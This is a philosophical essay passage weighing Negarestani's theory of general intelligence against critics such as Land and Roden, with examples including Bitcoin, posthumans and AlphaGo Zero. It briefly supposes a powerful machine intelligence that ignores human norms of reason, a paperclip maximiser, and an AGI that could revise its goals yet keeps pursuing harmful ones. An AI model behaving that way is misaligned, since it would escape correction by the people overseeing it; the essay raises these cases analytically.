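Writers on both sides of this dispute try to explain why their opponents are wrong. Belkin says that the arrival of AGI provokes strong feelings because it challenges human exceptionalism, as Copernicus and Darwin did. Seth traces the expectation of conscious AI partly to the same exceptionalism. Goldfeder and colleagues suspect that people call human intelligence general to flatter themselves.

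Some of these explanations may be correct, but none of them refutes the belief it explains. Learning that someone doubts AGI out of wounded pride gives us good reason to ignore her hunches, but it has no bearing on an argument she can state and defend.

Negarestani's charge is more useful when it prompts people to look for a missing reason in an argument than for a motive behind it. Dreyfus's claim that a mind needs a body like ours has a gap, whatever he felt about machines, because what chairs mean to us doesn't show what minds in general need. Maudlin's point about origins would hold even if he had made it out of vanity.

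## Whether the critics' own standard of reason is parochial

Negarestani holds that nothing is generally intelligent unless it can use language, make judgements and defend them with reasons. Humans are the only creatures known to do all this. By the test we applied to Searle and Dreyfus, his claim is parochial if that fact about humans is his only reason for it.

Negarestani has another reason for thinking that any mind that judges needs others to talk to. In Le's account of *Intelligence and Spirit*, the automaton Kanzi has only its own impressions until two other automata, Sue and Matata, report things that contradict them. Kanzi then learns that how things seem may differ from how they are. Negarestani thinks a mind that couldn't draw this distinction couldn't make true or false judgements. This reason doesn't refer to humans, so by that test the argument isn't parochial.

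The argument may still prove less than Negarestani needs. Suppose a lone robot's camera shows a bent stick in water, while its hand registers a straight one. If the robot learns to rely on its hand in such cases, it seems to have begun to separate appearance from reality without anyone's help. Negarestani could reply that it has only learned which sensor leads to fewer failed grasps, and that failing to grasp a stick differs from believing something false about it. He would then have to explain why only conversation can make such a failure count as an error.

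### Land on intelligence without reasons

The British philosopher Nick Land expects capitalism to produce a machine intelligence that humans can neither understand nor survive. Negarestani wrote his first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), under Land's influence. *Intelligence and Spirit* never names Land, but Le considers him its main target and finds his answer in blog drafts of a book about Bitcoin. The argument runs roughly as follows:

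1. A system is intelligent if it reliably separates what is real, or what works, from what isn't or doesn't.
2. Some systems do this without anyone giving or asking for reasons.
3. Reasoning is therefore only one form of intelligence, and others may be better.
4. So an intelligence greater than ours need not honour our norms of reason.

Le concludes that Negarestani is the parochial one, because he mistakes the human kind of intelligence for the only kind.

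Land's main example is Bitcoin, which he says produces "binding decisions without a referee". Digital files are easy to copy, so digital money needs a way to stop people from spending the same coin twice. Banks do this by keeping accounts that their customers have to trust. With Bitcoin, many computers keep copies of one public ledger. To add a batch of payments, a computer must solve a puzzle by trial and error, and the network accepts the version of the ledger that took the most work. A cheat with a tenth of the computing power who was six batches behind would have about one chance in 530,000 of ever catching up.

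However, the ledger can settle who owns which bitcoins only because owning a bitcoin means being listed in the ledger. It can't settle whether a seller sent the goods. Its rules don't remove the need for human judgement either. In August 2010 someone used a bug to create far more than the 21 million bitcoins that were ever supposed to exist. The software accepted the transaction, but people judged that this was a mistake and wrote a new version that rejected it.

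Land's conclusion doesn't depend on Bitcoin, though. Le also mentions networks of simple units whose connections produce complex behaviour without explicit rules. On Legg and Hutter's definition, such a network could be far more intelligent than any human without ever giving a reason. Negarestani can refuse to call it generally intelligent, but it would be just as powerful.

The difference matters because Negarestani, as Le explains him, concludes that we need not fear a malevolent AGI, since a machine with concepts and autonomy would have ideals that reasoning could correct. This applies at most to machines that meet his conditions. Even a machine that could revise its goals might not do so, just as a swindler may follow an argument against fraud and go on cheating people.

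The Effective Altruism Forum's review, *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence and Spirit*, points out that the book doesn't engage with arguments about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals people would want them to have. A standard example of misalignment is a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Moynihan attributes such fears to a habit of reducing meaning to maximising something. But a machine that maximises paperclips would be just as dangerous even if that habit leads to a bad theory of mind.

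Land also argues that all intelligent systems share one ultimate aim. An agent needs intelligence to get whatever it wants, so he infers that it really wants intelligence. This doesn't follow. Most people who want to go somewhere have to go through a door first, but going through doors is not their ultimate aim. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Le's complaint against Negarestani, because Land is making a claim about what every possible mind must be like.

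Negarestani replied to Land by name in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, 2025), an openly polemical text written to be read aloud. He accuses Land of treating selection, whether by markets, war or time, as the final test of what is true. He grants that hunting and being hunted probably helped cognition to evolve, but denies that this makes winning the standard of good thinking. A chess player may win by moving a rook while her opponent is out of the room, but only the rules of chess make this cheating rather than another way to win.

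He adds that what survives depends on an environment that people partly make. A factory that thrives while it can dump waste for free may close once it has to pay. Its earlier success showed only that it suited the rules at the time, which doesn't mean it deserved to survive.

These are good reasons to deny that winning makes anyone right, but they don't show that the winner must be able to reason. One of Negarestani's own examples suggests otherwise. In Jack London's novel *The Sea-Wolf*, Captain Wolf Larsen lectures about survival, while his brother Death Larsen, who can barely read, relies on bribery, sabotage and cruelty. Negarestani uses the brothers to show that a person's success or ruin doesn't validate their philosophy. But Death Larsen gets by without a philosophy, and Land's argument requires only that this be possible.

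Negarestani also explains Land's popularity at length, blaming an exhausted left that wants to feel radical and a far right in search of a vocabulary. He complains that Land treats every objection as a symptom and so avoids answering it. But explaining why people enjoy reading Land doesn't answer him either, so Negarestani's case rests on his arguments about norms and selection.

### Roden on minds we cannot know in advance

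In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), the philosopher David Roden asks whether we can say what makes something posthuman without assuming that humans have an essence. His answer, as he puts it in *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), is to define posthumans as agents that technology has made independent of human society. A factory robot is still human in a wide sense if its existence depends on its usefulness to people. If robots mined their own ore and built their own successors, with no human users, they would be posthuman in Roden's sense, however their minds worked. Roden doesn't claim to know what a greater intelligence would want.

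His objection to accounts like Brandom's, which Negarestani builds on, can be set out in four steps:

1. These accounts of concept use rest on human experience and human social practices.
2. Posthumans would come from technology that doesn't exist yet, so we don't know how much they would differ from us.
3. Nobody has shown that every possible agent must share the features these accounts describe.
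4. So the accounts can't tell us in advance what posthuman minds must be like.

Negarestani would reject the third step, since he thinks any mind that judges needs language and community. Roden has two ways of defending that step. One is what he calls "dark phenomenology", which *against non philosophical humanism* (2018) lists among the assumptions behind his view. This is the idea that some features of our experience are hidden from us even while we have it. For example, people can see that two very similar shades of red differ when they are side by side, but may be unable to say later which one they saw. If we can't fully describe our own experience, we are badly placed to say what all experience requires.

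This is more of a problem for Kant than for Negarestani, who relies mainly on what people do with language. Roden's other argument does apply to Negarestani. In *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, Roden contends that Sellars's and Brandom's theories ultimately depend on how an ideal interpreter would understand a creature's behaviour. On Brandom's account, a noise made by a future creature is a claim if others treat the creature as committed to something by it. But what they do is also just behaviour until someone interprets it as holding the creature to a commitment.

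The theory's implications then depend on which concepts the interpreter has. If she has only human concepts, then a creature that humans can't interpret has no concepts by definition. If she can have any concepts at all, the theory tells us little about what posthumans must share with us. In *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, Roden sees a wider attachment to the human case among philosophers, including left-wing thinkers who favour drastic technological change but keep a human ideal of rational self-mastery.

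Negarestani replies, in a passage that Le quotes, that people who talk about an unbounded posthuman intelligence never explain what makes it count as intelligence or how anyone could identify it. We couldn't recognise a mind that had nothing in common with ours. Donald Davidson similarly argued that we could have no evidence that a creature was speaking a language if we could never translate any of it.

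By itself, this point concerns whether we could recognize a mind, not whether one exists. A well-compressed message looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to unpack it, so someone who intercepted it might have no evidence of a sender even though there was one. To reach a conclusion about minds, Negarestani would have to add that being a mind *consists* in being interpretable. Even then, the interpreters wouldn't have to be human, since two posthumans might understand each other perfectly while we understood neither.

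The reply is more effective against Roden's own position. He calls posthumans agents, but he also holds that philosophers can't settle what an agent is by analysing concepts alone. Independence from humans isn't enough to make something an agent, since volcanoes are independent of humans too. He needs at least a rough idea of agency, and he can get one only from the agents we know. So he can't hold that we know nothing about what posthumans would share with us. He can still hold that features we find in humans may not be limits on other minds, which is enough to put the burden of proof on Negarestani.

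### Criticising reason with reason

A different objection doesn't need any imagined posthumans. Negarestani wants to find out which features of human minds are accidental, but he is human himself:

1. To separate the accidental features from the essential ones, a critic has to examine human experience.
2. She can do this only with human senses, languages and theories.
3. If these distort what she examines, they may also distort her criticism of them.
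4. She can check the criticism only by the same means, which raises the same doubt again.
5. So she can never know that she has separated the features correctly.

According to Le, Negarestani answers people who push such doubts to the limit by describing a "greedy sceptic" who says we can't know anything and then confidently presents a theory of why not. That works against someone who claims to *know* that reason is unreliable, but a more careful sceptic can borrow her opponent's assumptions to expose a conflict. Similarly, we can show that a clock is wrong by first supposing that it is right. If it shows midnight while the sun is overhead, the supposition must be false.

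A better reply is that people can correct errors without a perfect standard to compare them with. Toolmakers had this problem when they wanted flat metal plates but had no flat surface for testing them. Grinding two plates until they fit together isn't enough, because a bulge in one may fit a hollow in the other. Three plates solve the problem. In the simplest case, let *a*, *b* and *c* be the size of each plate's bulge, with a negative number for a hollow. If every pair fits, then:

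a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0

The only solution is that all three numbers are zero, so the plates are flat.

The method works because each plate can reveal errors in the others. Errors that everyone shares are harder to find. People can't normally see ultraviolet light, so comparing what different people saw would not have revealed it. In 1801 the German scientist Johann Ritter discovered it by noticing that a silver salt darkened just beyond the violet end of a spectrum. He needed his eyes to see the darkening, but the salt was responding to light that his eyes could not detect.

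In a 2025 text for Triple Ampersand, Negarestani makes this kind of correction central to reason. He defines rationality as practices that "force revision to meet resistance", such as counterarguments, replication and the possibility of being shown wrong. He admits that a creature able to revise its beliefs can also produce "better errors", so he thinks it needs institutions to catch them. He also accepts that reality always exceeds any finite account of it. He can therefore concede that we can never be certain which features are essential, while denying that this makes criticism pointless.

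*The philosophical disability of reason* objects that Negarestani treats philosophers' doubts about the limits of reason as a mere failure of mind, although philosophy began with such doubts. The later text partly answers this objection by treating the possibility of being wrong as part of what reason is. But it still leaves no room for a truth that we could respect only by not trying to grasp it.

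Human enquiry can improve by correcting itself, but this doesn't show that every mind must improve in the same way. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It changed how it played in response to losses, though it had no language and nobody gave it counterarguments. It was far from generally intelligent, since it played only one game and could not question its goal, but it shows that a system can revise what it does in response to failure without exchanging reasons.

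If Negarestani's standard requires only encountering resistance, it isn't especially human, but many simple learners satisfy it. If the resistance must include public argument, he still has to explain why every other kind of mind would need it too.

### A starting point open to revision

Negarestani can also reply that soft parochialism was only a starting point. He calls treating ourselves as a toy AGI "incomplete at best and fundamentally crude at worst". In his earlier essay *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, he denies that anyone can define the human once and for all and then use that definition as an axiom. In 2025 he described the "inhuman" as a power of revision inside the human, not something alien outside it.

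This is a good answer if his own conditions are open to revision too. But Le reports that the book presents language and community as necessary for mind. If someone proposed dropping these conditions, Negarestani could say that this person would have to give reasons, and so would already be relying on language and community. That may be true of anyone who joins the argument, but it doesn't show that a mind outside the argument needs language.

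To make the conditions provisional in practice, he would have to say what might lead him to give one up. For example, if a solitary machine without language designed experiments and abandoned theories when they failed, he might accept it as evidence that general intelligence doesn't need a community. If he instead said that the machine couldn't be generally intelligent because it wasn't accountable to anyone, the condition would be part of his definition, and no discovery about minds could count against it.

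The artist Grégory Chatonsky argues in *Une finitude inhumaine / An Inhuman Finitude*, a reply to the 2025 text, that humans have always exceeded their limits through tools, and that AI now changes thinking from within, because language models are trained on what people have thought and written. He wrote a novel in 2019 with a version of GPT-2, an early language model, and by the end he could no longer tell his own sentences from the program's. If our tools shape how we judge, we revise ourselves less deliberately than Negarestani's account suggests. Answerability is still possible, though, since an author can defend or withdraw a sentence without knowing whether they or the program first produced it.

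### From philosophy to a working system

Even someone who accepts Negarestani's conditions may wonder how to build anything that meets them. In a Glass Bead essay responding to an earlier text by Negarestani, Sacilotto says that any functionalist theory of thought has to explain where mere physical process ends and thought begins, and how sapience could develop from sentience.

Even for a heart, functionalists need a reason to say that its function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise. Following the philosopher Jay Rosenberg, Sacilotto answers that hearts exist today because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive. An artificial mind has no such ancestry, so its designers would need another way to tell its functions from its side effects, perhaps by looking at what its training rewarded.

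Kanzi's story doesn't settle how sapience develops, partly because Sue and Matata can already reason when Kanzi meets them. Their conversations explain how a newcomer could join a community of speakers but not how the first speakers arose. Le describes a further step in which automata break continuous cries into a small set of separate sounds. Ten sounds give ten signals if used singly, but a thousand in sequences of three. As with the vervet monkeys' calls, however, having more signals doesn't by itself turn any of them into claims.

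Moynihan, a sympathetic reviewer, finds something closer to a practical proposal in the book. He describes it as setting out a "curriculum" for raising a child AGI, which develops an idea of Alan Turing's. But according to the Effective Altruism Forum's review, the book contains little about deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on which today's leading AI systems depend. An engineer could use the curriculum to decide the order in which to develop abilities, but would have to look elsewhere for a way to train them.

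Negarestani's 2025 text gives more practical advice about institutions than about machines. He says that thinking can't control events, but that people can use it to design ways to contest, audit and withdraw decisions and repair the damage. A hospital that used a diagnostic program could follow this advice by recording the grounds for each recommendation and letting patients appeal. The hospital would then be answerable for the program, as Air Canada was for its chatbot, but this wouldn't help an engineer build a program that could answer for itself.
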